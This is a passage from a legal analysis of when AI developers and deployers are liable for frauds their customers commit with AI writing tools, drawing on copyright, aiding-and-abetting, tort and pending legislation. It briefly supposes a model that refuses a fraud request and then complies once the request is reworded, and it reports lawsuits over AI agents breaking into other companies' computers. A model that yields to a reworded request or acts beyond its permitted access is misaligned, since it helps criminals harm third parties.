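A payment reminder is much more like sugar than morphine. A large water company sends far more than 3,000 of them a month, so the deployer can infer very little from volume alone. The 300 vendor names are better evidence because, like Tate's orders, they don't fit the customer. But the deployer in variant B probably isn't a conspirator under *Direct Sales*, since it never encouraged the reminders and earns the same subscription fee whatever the customer writes.

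### Video recorders and file-sharing software

In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder, which some buyers used to copy television programmes without permission. Sony had at most constructive knowledge of this. The U.S. Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement, copyright law's main form of secondary liability, if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. The Court mainly worried that a stricter rule would give the studios control over a machine that millions of people used lawfully.

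The Court also pointed out that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the sale. The developer in variant C is in much the same position, but the deployer of a hosted app stays in contact with its users. Anderson (2025) therefore argued in *Reasonable Intelligence* that the *Sony* rule might protect a model's developer only if it had no ongoing relationship with its users.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against two companies even though their file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because they had distributed it "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) sets out the evidence of that purpose. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that copyright suits had shut down. They hadn't tried to build filters for infringing files, and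 they sold advertising, so they earned more the more people used the software. The Court said the lack of filters wouldn't have been enough for liability by itself.

The seller in variant D would lose under *Grokster*'s reasoning, since it advertised the unlawful use. The deployer in variant B did nothing comparable.

### Social networks, guns and parcels

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) is more useful for fraud cases because the Court based its analysis on the common law of aiding and abetting. A gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. They sued under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

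The Court took its test from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which has three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrong that caused injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of its role in illegal activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The family satisfied the first two elements, but the Court ruled unanimously against them on the third. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so the less a defendant helped, the more it must have known to be liable, and vice versa. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that the attackers had used the platforms to plan the shooting. The Court called the companies' conduct "passive nonfeasance" and found no duty to cut off customers who turned out to be using a service for crime.

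The deployer in variant B would cite that last point, but it was much closer to the wrong than the social networks were. Its app composed the messages that the victims relied on, whereas the networks had no known connection to the shooting. *Halberstam* itself is an awkward precedent for the supplier of a writing tool. The court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she hadn't known about it in advance. She had typed letters and kept records for his sales of stolen goods. Typing letters is innocent work, but she did it for years for one man in suspicious circumstances, while the deployer's app is open to anyone.

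Two years later the Court decided Mexico's suit against American gun makers over sales to traffickers. To get around the federal statute that shields gun companies, Mexico had to show that seven manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court held 9-0 that Mexico's complaint didn't plausibly allege this. Justice Kagan wrote, in an opinion quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), that a manufacturer doesn't become an accomplice just because it fails to stop independent dealers from breaking the law. Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring a merchant to knowingly take steps to promote the crime. A merchant isn't liable just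 for knowing that "in some fraction of cases misuse will occur".

Every AI company knows that much about its own product, so *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* together protect both suppliers in variant A from an aiding-and-abetting claim. They offer less protection once someone has identified a particular customer.

Just Security compares two criminal cases involving companies whose customers used their services for crime. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited prostitution ads to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. Just Security suggests that three things separated the companies: how detailed their help was,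 whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around crime.

Those signs conflict for a writing app. It gives very detailed help, and if a user asks it to make a message sound less suspicious, it does roughly what Backpage's editors did. But it gives the same help to honest customers and didn't build its business around fraud. A prosecutor would probably see variant B as closer to FedEx than to Backpage, unless internal messages showed that staff wanted to keep the fraudster as a customer.

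### *Cox v. Sony*: serving customers after 163,148 notices

*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026, resembles variant B more than the earlier cases do because the supplier kept serving customers after specific complaints. In about two years, Cox, an internet provider, received 163,148 notices sent on behalf of Sony and other music companies. Each notice identified an internet address that someone had apparently used to share music illegally.

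Ochoa describes Cox's response as a 13-strike policy, which started with polite warnings and could end in termination. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also produced messages in which employees seemed keener to protect revenue than to act on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded Sony and the other copyright owners $1 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept supplying internet service to people it knew would infringe.

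All nine justices disagreed with the appeals court. Writing for seven of them in the opinion reproduced by Duke Law School, Justice Thomas held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in just two ways:

- *Inducement*: the provider actively encouraged infringement, as in *Grokster*.
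- *Tailoring*: the provider sold a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither, and knowing about infringement while continuing the service was not enough to make it liable, however many notices it received. Thomas's main reason was that the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for someone else's infringement. Courts had added some secondary liability anyway, and he was "loath to expand" it. He also noted that the two routes to liability match the two Congress wrote into patent law.

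Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to allowing only two ways to prove intent. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third. In her view, that also requires intent, but a court can infer it when a defendant knows that a wrong is substantially certain to follow and goes ahead anyway. Cox didn't know enough to meet that test, because a notice identified a household's or university's connection and Cox couldn't tell which person had shared the music. She warned that under the majority's rule a provider could, without risking liability, sell a connection to a customer who admits that his last provider cut him off for piracy.

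Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony couldn't take back a Betamax once it was sold, but Cox could stop serving a subscriber at any time. Duke's editors add that decades of appellate decisions had based liability on knowledge, and that the phrase "tailored to infringement" appears in neither *Sony* nor *Grokster*. These are fair objections to the majority's account of precedent, but the majority's rule had seven votes and is the law for copyright.

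The Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling could greatly affect copyright claims against AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that claims over users' infringement will become harder to win. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* argues that the ruling extends *Sony*'s protection to companies with continuing customer relationships. That reading removes the limit Anderson had proposed. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) notes that a company would still be exposed to liability if it promoted infringing uses or built workflows specifically for unauthorized copying.

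### How far *Cox* carries to fraud

*Cox* binds judges only in copyright cases, because the Court was interpreting the Copyright Act. Claims for fraud and for helping with fraud mostly arise under state law, on which state courts have the final say. Thomas's main reason also applies poorly to fraud. He didn't want to add liability that Congress had not written into the statute, but judges developed both the civil wrong of deceit and most of the rules on helping with it.

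Many of those rules follow the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Marquette Law School's *Copyright and the Restatement of Torts* (2025) explains that since 1939 the Restatement has held liable anyone who "knows that the other's conduct constitutes a breach of duty" and substantially assists it. The helper doesn't need to want the wrong to succeed. Boyden (2025), who wrote the post, had urged the Supreme Court to adopt this standard for copyright. He thought the jury had heard enough evidence to find Cox liable under it.

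Sotomayor and Boyden both applied aiding-and-abetting law to Cox and reached opposite results, partly because they disagreed about whether it requires intent. States also differ on this, and a few, including Texas, have never clearly recognised a civil claim for aiding and abetting. The six firms' case against the deployer could therefore depend heavily on where they sue.

In a state that follows the Restatement, the firms would have a reasonable claim in variant B if staff read the complaints and believed them. They might even win under Sotomayor's stricter approach. Cox couldn't tell who in a household was sharing music, but the deployer has one customer on one account and can read what that customer wrote. Once a vendor has shown that a reminder in its name was fake, the deployer can be fairly sure the next one from the same account will be fake too.

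The facts differ in other ways that hurt the deployer. Cox only carried other people's files, while the app writes the text. Cutting off a household's internet also punishes everyone who lives there, and people need internet access far more than any particular marketing app. A judge who reads *Cox* as protecting an essential service would have little reason to extend it to the deployer.

Suppliers will cite *Cox* anyway, and it may persuade judges who already distrust secondary liability. But it's unclear how strictly lower courts will follow *Cox* even in copyright cases. Ochoa reports that one court has already distinguished it, on grounds he considers weak. *Taamneh* is probably the bigger obstacle for fraud victims, because there the Court was describing the common law.

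Trademark law will be an early test of what a supplier must know. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that this is almost the rule the Court rejected in *Cox*, and expects defendants to attack it. The vendors whose names the user used might have such a claim, but the six firms that lost the money would not.

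### Four possible standards

A legislature writing a rule for fraud isn't bound by these cases. It could require one of four states of mind, each of which would give suppliers different reasons to watch their customers.

A plaintiff would usually prove *intent* by showing that the supplier encouraged fraud or built a tool for it. This standard is the easiest for honest suppliers to plan around, and it gives them no reason to refuse honest customers. But it also gives them no legal reason to act on complaints. Under this standard, the deployer in variant B could read both letters, believe them and keep charging for the subscription.

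*Actual knowledge of a specific fraud* means that someone at the company knew what a particular account was doing. This standard gives a supplier good reason to act on a credible complaint, but also a reason to avoid reading complaints. The doctrine of willful blindness only partly solves this problem. According to Ochoa, the Supreme Court required in a 2011 patent case that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who tells staff to stop opening the abuse inbox would probably meet that test, but a company that never set up an abuse inbox might not. Because a complaint can give a supplier the knowledge that makes it liable, the supplier also needs some way to tell a defrauded vendor from a malicious competitor.

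*Constructive knowledge*, which is close to the FTC's "reason to know", gives the deployer in variant B a reason to read the complaints and search its logs. But courts must decide which facts count as warnings. A company can protect itself by keeping fewer records if a court considers only what it actually holds, while asking what a careful company would have collected turns the standard into negligence. Hindsight can also distort the judgment. Three hundred vendor names look damning once six firms have lost money, but a customer with eight vendor names could easily be a bookkeeper.

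*General awareness* means knowing that some customers commit fraud. Every AI company knows this, so a standard that required only general awareness would amount to strict liability for customers' frauds. *Taamneh* rejects that standard for aiding and abetting because general awareness is only one of the three elements.

Liability based on general awareness would lead to mass refusal. Suppose an average account earns the deployer $300 in profit, and a fraudulent one costs it $120,000 in damages. If the deployer pays for every fraud, it loses money on any account with more than a 1 in 400 chance of belonging to a fraudster ($300 ÷ $120,000 = 0.25 percent). It would do best to close all such accounts, even though 399 of every 400 at that threshold are honest. Under either knowledge standard, keeping an account with a 1 in 400 chance of fraud would normally cost it nothing.

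If the law required intent, a deployer that knowingly kept helping a fraudster could escape liability. But if general awareness that some customers commit fraud were enough, a deployer would be liable even when it had no way to tell which customers those were. The dispute is therefore over whether to require actual knowledge or accept constructive knowledge, meaning what the deployer should have known.

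### Florida's proposal for criminal liability

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed making AI companies criminally liable when their products aid or abet a crime. He had been investigating OpenAI since April over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that the proposal would also hold companies accountable when scammers use their platforms.

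Florida's proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Companies with "practical control" over matters such as design, training and safety settings would face fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. A court could also suspend a company's business in Florida, and FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* says this could follow a conviction.

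The practical-control test would easily cover the deployer and developer of the hosted app. It might also cover the developer in variant C, because The Capitolist (2026) lists design, training, deployment "or" safety settings, and that developer designed and trained the model. This could be enough even though the developer now has no control over what the user does with it. If the legislature wrote "and" instead, the developer would have a good argument that it wasn't covered.

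The most important part of the proposal is how much knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, but Uthmeier's office didn't specify this or release full legislative language, The Capitolist reports. Florida law already treats anyone who aids or abets a crime as a principal, according to materials from the Florida Attorney General's Office, so a bill that kept the usual requirement of intent might change little beyond the penalties. In variant A, a bill that required only that the product be involved in a crime would make both suppliers criminals. That would be extremely harsh, and the bill would be vulnerable to challenge because courts have long been reluctant to punish people who distribute speech without knowing what it contains.

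At the time of the announcement, legislators had no bill to vote on. CBS News reported that they wouldn't consider one until the regular session began in March, unless the state called a special session.

### Can a model's processing count as the company's knowledge?

A company has no mind, so courts usually treat it as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. In variant B, perhaps no employee looked at the account, but the model processed all 3,000 requests. Today's models can often recognise a scam when asked about it. No court seems to have decided whether that processing counts as the company's knowledge.

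The argument for treating the company as knowing what its model processes is that the model has replaced a clerk. If a human typist had prepared reminders for 300 vendors, the law would treat the company as knowing whatever the typist noticed, and it seems odd that automating the job should change that. In *Taamneh* the Court stressed that the recommendation algorithms were indifferent to content. That is harder to say of a language model, which has to respond to the meaning of a request to write a sensible reply.

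Uthmeier made a similar comparison about the Florida shooting. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT "was a person", prosecutors would be charging it with murder. But he also said his decision about the company would depend on its internal policies and training materials, which are evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and decided.

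The main argument against attributing what a model detects to its operator is that the model processes every request, so the operator would "know" the contents of every conversation. A standard meant to be demanding would then be met for millions of users at once. Another argument is that the law attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer partly because employees have a duty to report what they learn, and a model has no such duty. What it detects reaches no one unless someone has built a way for it to raise an alarm.

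Singapore's highest court faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by software at absurd prices. The court looked at what the programmer knew rather than at the program. But it limited its reasoning to software that, like the program in that case, follows fixed rules. Developers can't predict each reply from a language model as they can with such software.

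Attribution might not help the six firms much. Each reminder looked ordinary, and if the app handled each request separately, the model never processed all 300 names together. A court would have to combine the requests. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew, but other courts have been wary of finding a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

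The records around the model are likely to matter more. Suppose the deployer's fraud detector flagged the account, and the flag sat in a queue that nobody checked. The flag supports constructive knowledge whether or not the detector "knew" anything, because the company held it, like an unopened complaint. If a manager had turned the alerts off because they were inconvenient, that would support willful blindness too. The same goes for a log showing that the model refused a request as apparent fraud, then complied when the user reworded it.

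### The four variants under each standard

The table assumes that the victims can prove causation and that no immunity applies. It also assumes that proof of intent is enough under every standard, so a seller who sets out to help fraudsters is liable even without knowing which invoices the fraudsters sent.

| Variant | Intent | Actual knowledge of a specific fraud | Constructive knowledge | General awareness |
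|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary requests, no complaints | Neither supplier liable | Neither supplier liable | Neither supplier liable | Both liable |
| B: 300 vendor names, two complaints, service continues | Deployer probably not liable; developer not liable | Deployer liable if staff believed the complaints, or were willfully blind, but only for later reminders; developer not liable unless someone told it | Deployer probably liable if the complaints were specific, even if nobody read them; developer probably not liable | Both liable |
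| C: open-weight model on a private computer | Developer not liable | Developer not liable | Developer not liable, since it had no facts about this user | Developer liable |
| D: tool advertised for fake invoices | Seller liable | Seller liable | Seller liable | Seller liable |

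## Suing the developer for carelessness or a defective design

The six firms could try two claims that don't depend on what anyone knew about this user. In a negligence claim, they would argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care in training and releasing the model. In a *product liability* claim, they would argue that the developer sold a defective product. Under some versions of that claim, it wouldn't matter how careful the developer had been. The firms could also bring either claim against the deployer, but most people who favour these claims have developers in mind.

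### The case for making developers pay

The developer decides what the model will refuse to write, and that decision affects every app that runs on the model. The developer also earns money from all those apps, so it can spread a loss much more widely than a victim can. A developer with ten million paying customers could cover the whole $120,000 by charging each of them 1.2 cents. It could also buy insurance, and the insurer would then have a reason to ask about the model's safeguards.

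Insurance may be harder to get than this suggests. One flaw in a popular model can produce thousands of claims at once, which insurers dislike, and in late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. It also isn't obvious that the developer can prevent the loss most cheaply, since each of the six firms could have prevented its own loss with a phone call.

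Supporters of developer liability disagree about how strict it should be. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that existing state tort law could already hold AI companies to account, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted two model bills for states. Its *Product liability model bill* (2026) would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Its *Strict liability model bill* (2026) goes further. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and developers would be liable for open-weight models for five years after release. But this bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it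 wouldn't apply to six false invoices.

### An argument borrowed from deepfakes

The most developed legal argument concerns sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, often schoolgirls. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) want judges to hold the company that made the image generator liable under existing product liability law, since they expect regulators to act too late. They choose the company partly by elimination, because the users who make deepfakes are hard to identify and often can't pay, and Section 230 protects the platforms that spread them. The company also profits from the generator, knows about the harm and can add safeguards.

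They rely mainly on the *risk-utility test*, under which a design is defective if it lacks a cost-effective safety measure. For image generators, they propose making every sexual deepfake traceable to its creator and preventing users from depicting an identifiable person. A company that took reasonable measures of this kind wouldn't be liable, even if a deepfake hurt someone.

The argument by elimination works fairly well for fraud, where the user is also anonymous and has little money, but the two safeguards don't. The deployer's logs can already trace a payment reminder to an account, but the account may be in a false name, and finding the fraudster seldom gets the money back. A rule against using real names would be worse, because honest vendors use a payment-reminder app to write in the name of a real business, whereas there is almost no honest reason to make a sexual image of a real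 person without her consent. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues themselves say that the context should determine how much protection a tool needs, and that harmless output deserves a lower standard.

### Duty to a stranger, and the fraudster's crime

The six firms never dealt with the developer. At one time, that would have defeated a claim over a defective product. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let an injured driver sue the carmaker even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts later extended similar protection to bystanders. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues rely on this history to argue that an AI company owes a duty of care to everyone it can foresee its tool harming. They compare the company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable even though a child pulls the trigger.

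Developers can hardly claim that fraud is unforeseeable, since they publish accounts of the scammers they have banned. But foreseeable harm doesn't always create a duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no such duty in marketing and distribution to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court worried about the huge number of possible plaintiffs and their remote connection to the manufacturers. It left room for a duty if a manufacturer was a direct link in the causal chain and realistically able to prevent the harm. The deployer in variant B could fit that description, but the developer probably wouldn't in any variant except D, and there only if the seller trained its own model.

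The developer would also argue that the fraudster's deliberate crime broke the causal link between the model's design and the loss. This defence usually fails if the crime is the very danger that the defendant should have guarded against. A hotel that leaves broken locks on its doors can't simply blame the burglar, and the same goes for someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. But a language model, unlike that gun, benefits millions of people. The comparison therefore assumes that releasing the model without more safeguards was careless, which the firms still have to prove.

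### What reasonable care could mean

To prove carelessness, the firms would have to name a safeguard that the developer should have used, most obviously a filter that spots fraudulent letters. Such a filter might have the same error rates as the account filter described earlier, catching 90 percent of fraudulent letters and wrongly blocking 1 percent of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000,000 payment reminders were fraudulent, it would stop 90 of them and block 9,999 honest ones, so, as with accounts, few of its flags would be right, only about one in 112. The filter might still be worth having, because missing a fraud might be much worse than blocking an honest letter. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand gave a rough test for carelessness, which is whether the defendant skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the loss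 it could be expected to prevent.

In the invented case, 3,000 reminders took in $120,000, or $40 per reminder. At that rate, stopping 90 fraudulent reminders saves $3,600. The filter does more harm than good if each blocked letter costs an honest customer more than about 36 cents, and even the few minutes it takes to rewrite a letter are worth more than that. Having a person check each flagged letter doesn't help much, because at two minutes per letter and $30 an hour, the checks would cost about $10,000, and the checker often couldn't tell which letters were false.

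If a better filter wrongly flagged only one honest letter in 10,000, nearly half of its flags would be right. But it's hard to see how even a much more capable model could reach that accuracy from the letter alone, since an honest reminder and a fraudulent one may be identical except for the account number.

A gentler fix would be for the app to add a line to any draft that gives new bank details, asking the recipient to confirm them by phone. This would barely inconvenience honest vendors, and some might welcome it, but the fraudster could delete the line from all 3,000 letters at once.

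Reviewing accounts works much better. Suppose an employee reviews every account that has written in the names of more than 50 businesses. Of the 40 accounts that qualify, 39 belong to bookkeepers and agencies and one belongs to the user in variant B. At half an hour each, the reviews cost $600. If the user spreads the 3,000 reminders evenly over 300 names, the review happens after about 500 of them, and a reviewer who recognizes the fraud and closes the account prevents about $100,000 of the expected loss. Only one flag in 40 is right, but each wrong flag costs just $15 in staff time and doesn't block anyone's letters.

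These numbers are invented, but the advantage of looking at accounts is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten or more. A court could reasonably call a company careless for never looking. This weakens the developer position, because the deployer is usually the company that can look. The developer of a hosted model may see only the app's requests, not which customer made each one. For such a developer, reasonable care might mean asking deployers to attach a coded customer identifier to each request (OpenAI already encourages this), checking for strange patterns, and warning the deployer when it finds one.

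In variant C the developer can't see any requests, so the firms would have to argue that it was careless to release the model's parameters at all, or to release them without better training against fraud. For the first argument, they would have to show that the risk of fraud outweighed the value of all the model's honest uses. The second has the same problem as the filter, because a model that refuses to write payment reminders is useless to vendors, and one that writes them will also write them for fraudsters.

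### Is a language model a product?

A product liability claim requires a product, which the Restatement of Torts defines mainly as "tangible personal property". That definition doesn't fit a hosted model very well. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, but the EU's new product liability law expressly includes it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a 2022 Florida decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, and a magistrate judge's 2024 recommendation to reject Grindr's argument that its dating app wasn't a product.

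Their most important example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, took his own life. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and held that the app was a product, but only for claims arising from defects in the app itself. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

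The limit in *Garcia* would affect how the six firms wrote their complaint. They could object to the app itself because it never checks whether customers work for the vendors they name. If they objected that the reminders were too convincing, their complaint would be about the text, which courts are wary of treating as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that product liability law doesn't cover the ideas in a book. The court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers had designed it to do, but the payment-reminder app worked as designed.

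Losing this argument wouldn't be fatal, since a negligence claim doesn't require a product.

### Why a loss of money usually ends the claim

Even a victim who gets past these obstacles is likely to lose because of the *economic loss rule*. Under this rule, a defendant who carelessly causes someone to lose only money usually doesn't have to pay for the loss, although one who carelessly injures someone or damages their property generally has to pay for the financial consequences.

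One form of the rule applies to buyers, who normally have to rely on the contract of sale rather than tort law if a machine breaks down and hurts nobody. The form that matters to the six firms applies to strangers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), gas escaped from a storage site near Los Angeles for about four months and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

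Courts mainly worry that liability would have no sensible limit. If the businesses closest to the leak could sue, so could their suppliers, and then the suppliers' suppliers. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues face a similar problem because product liability law seldom compensates emotional harm without a physical injury. They argue that such limits exist to control the number of plaintiffs, and that a deepfake's victims are a well-defined group because it uses their images.

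The six firms could make much the same argument. The fraudster wrote to them directly and took a known sum from each, so they are unlike the suppliers of a shop near a gas leak. The developer would reply that anyone with an email address could become a victim over the model's lifetime. Both are right, and the outcome depends on whether a court considers only this fraud or every fraud the rule would cover.

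Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also say that carmakers are liable for defects even when the harm is purely economic. That is mostly true of customers who claim under a warranty, so it doesn't help firms that bought nothing from the developer.

Lawsuits over stolen payment cards are a closer comparison. Hackers steal card numbers from a shop with poor security, and the banks that issued the cards sue the shop for the cost of replacing them and refunding customers. As in the invented case, a stranger's carelessness allegedly helped a criminal cause a purely financial loss. Courts have disagreed about such claims. In 2016 a federal judge in Atlanta let banks' negligence claims against Home Depot go ahead. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected similar claims against Schnuck Markets, a grocery chain, partly because contracts within the card networks already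 dealt with such losses. The six firms have a somewhat better argument than the banks had, because no contract deals with the firms' losses.

The result also depends on which state's law applies. New Jersey's highest court, in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), let an airline sue over business it lost when a chemical leak forced it to evacuate its terminal. The court allowed such claims if the defendant should have foreseen harm to a particular, identifiable group. A deployer that has received complaints naming the fraudster's targets fits that test quite well, but a developer that knows only that fraud happens does not.

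A fraud victim could get past the economic loss rule in three ways. A court could find a special relationship between the supplier and the victims, perhaps because someone had warned the supplier about them. The victim could sue for knowingly helping with the fraud, since the rule doesn't usually protect deliberate wrongdoing. Or a legislature could pass a statute that covers financial loss. The first two depend on facts that will seldom be true of a developer, so to sue the developer in variant A, a victim realistically needs the statute.

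### Lawsuits against OpenAI

States have sued OpenAI repeatedly in 2026, but none of the suits appears to be based on fraud that other people committed with its tools. Florida sued in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states coordinated their actions and share lawyers.

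In October, the states mainly alleged that OpenAI had called its products safe when they weren't. The harms they describe include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. Some are financial, but in the example Bernard and Hendrix give, bad tax advice, the chatbot's own user loses the money. The states also complain about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that broke into other companies' computers. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children and is reviewing misaligned models.

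The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which lets them avoid several obstacles the six firms face. A state that proves a company made misleading safety claims normally doesn't have to show that the company owed a duty to a particular stranger. But the wrong in such a case is that the company deceived its customers, and the six firms weren't customers and probably never read anything OpenAI or any other developer said about safety. A state could bring a similar case about fraud if a developer had exaggerated how well its model refuses to help scammers.

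California sued OpenAI in November. Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety. The theory could suit harm spread over thousands of people, and California has used it successfully against makers of lead paint. But the usual remedy is to stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up, so even a successful suit over fraud might not repay any victims.

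The widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting is closer to the invented case in one respect, because she is suing OpenAI over a crime a user committed against someone else. A ruling in her favour on duty of care, or on the gunman's intervening crime, would help fraud victims on the same issues. It wouldn't help them with the economic loss rule, because her claim is over a death, not a purely financial loss.

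### Would the bills in Congress cover fraud?

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would largely remove the economic loss rule from the cases it covers, because it defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and fraud is certainly a foreseeable misuse.

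The bill has two limits that would matter in variant A. The victim must show that the carelessness or defect was a *proximate cause* of the loss, so the developer could still blame the fraudster. In a design case, the victim must also normally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the risk, which raises the filter problem again. The bill counts training and testing as part of design but doesn't mention watching accounts, the safeguard most likely to work. Warnings wouldn't help either, because the fraudster is the person who would read them.

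The six firms may not be able to sue at all. The section that creates the right to sue gives it to federal and state attorneys general, "an individual" and classes of individuals, although the bill defines a "person" to include companies and the headings of its liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean only a human being. On that reading, the elderly home buyer in Missouri could sue over a fraudulent email but the six firms couldn't. This may just be careless drafting, since the bill's findings express concern about small businesses, and Congress could fix it by changing one word.

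The American Association for Justice backs the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The association represents trial lawyers, who would gain work from the bill.

Hawley's newer proposal, with Senator Chris Murphy, is much narrower. Roll Call says it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it concerns hacking incidents and would create both civil and criminal liability. It might cover a fraud in which an AI agent broke into a vendor's mailbox and sent invoices from it. The user in the invented case didn't break into anything, so the six firms would get nothing under this proposal.

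The duty of care that Senate negotiators discussed in September would probably not cover ordinary fraud either, since they aimed it at catastrophic risks. It might also give victims no right to sue. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send in government auditors (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Reuters couldn't establish what "reasonable" would mean. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

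Two discussion drafts might do more for fraud victims. Senator Blackburn's would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, including financial harm, and Barnes & Thornburg note that it would let states pass stronger protections. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released in draft in October, would help with the duty to strangers by making it easier for third parties to sue developers. But *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as dealing with harm caused by developers' AI agents, and an app that only drafts letters for a person to send may not count as an agent.

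Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to introduce it again. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act would also need a new Democratic sponsor.

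## What the EU requires of general-purpose model providers

The European Union already has a statute on general-purpose models, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, while Congress is still debating drafts. The Act works much like product safety law. Companies must meet requirements before and after they put AI on the market, and regulators can fine those that don't comply. The Act doesn't specify who must compensate the victim of a fraud.

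American companies also have to comply if they offer a model or an app in the EU. Suppose the app in the invented case is sold there and some of the six firms are European.

### The Act's "provider" and "deployer"

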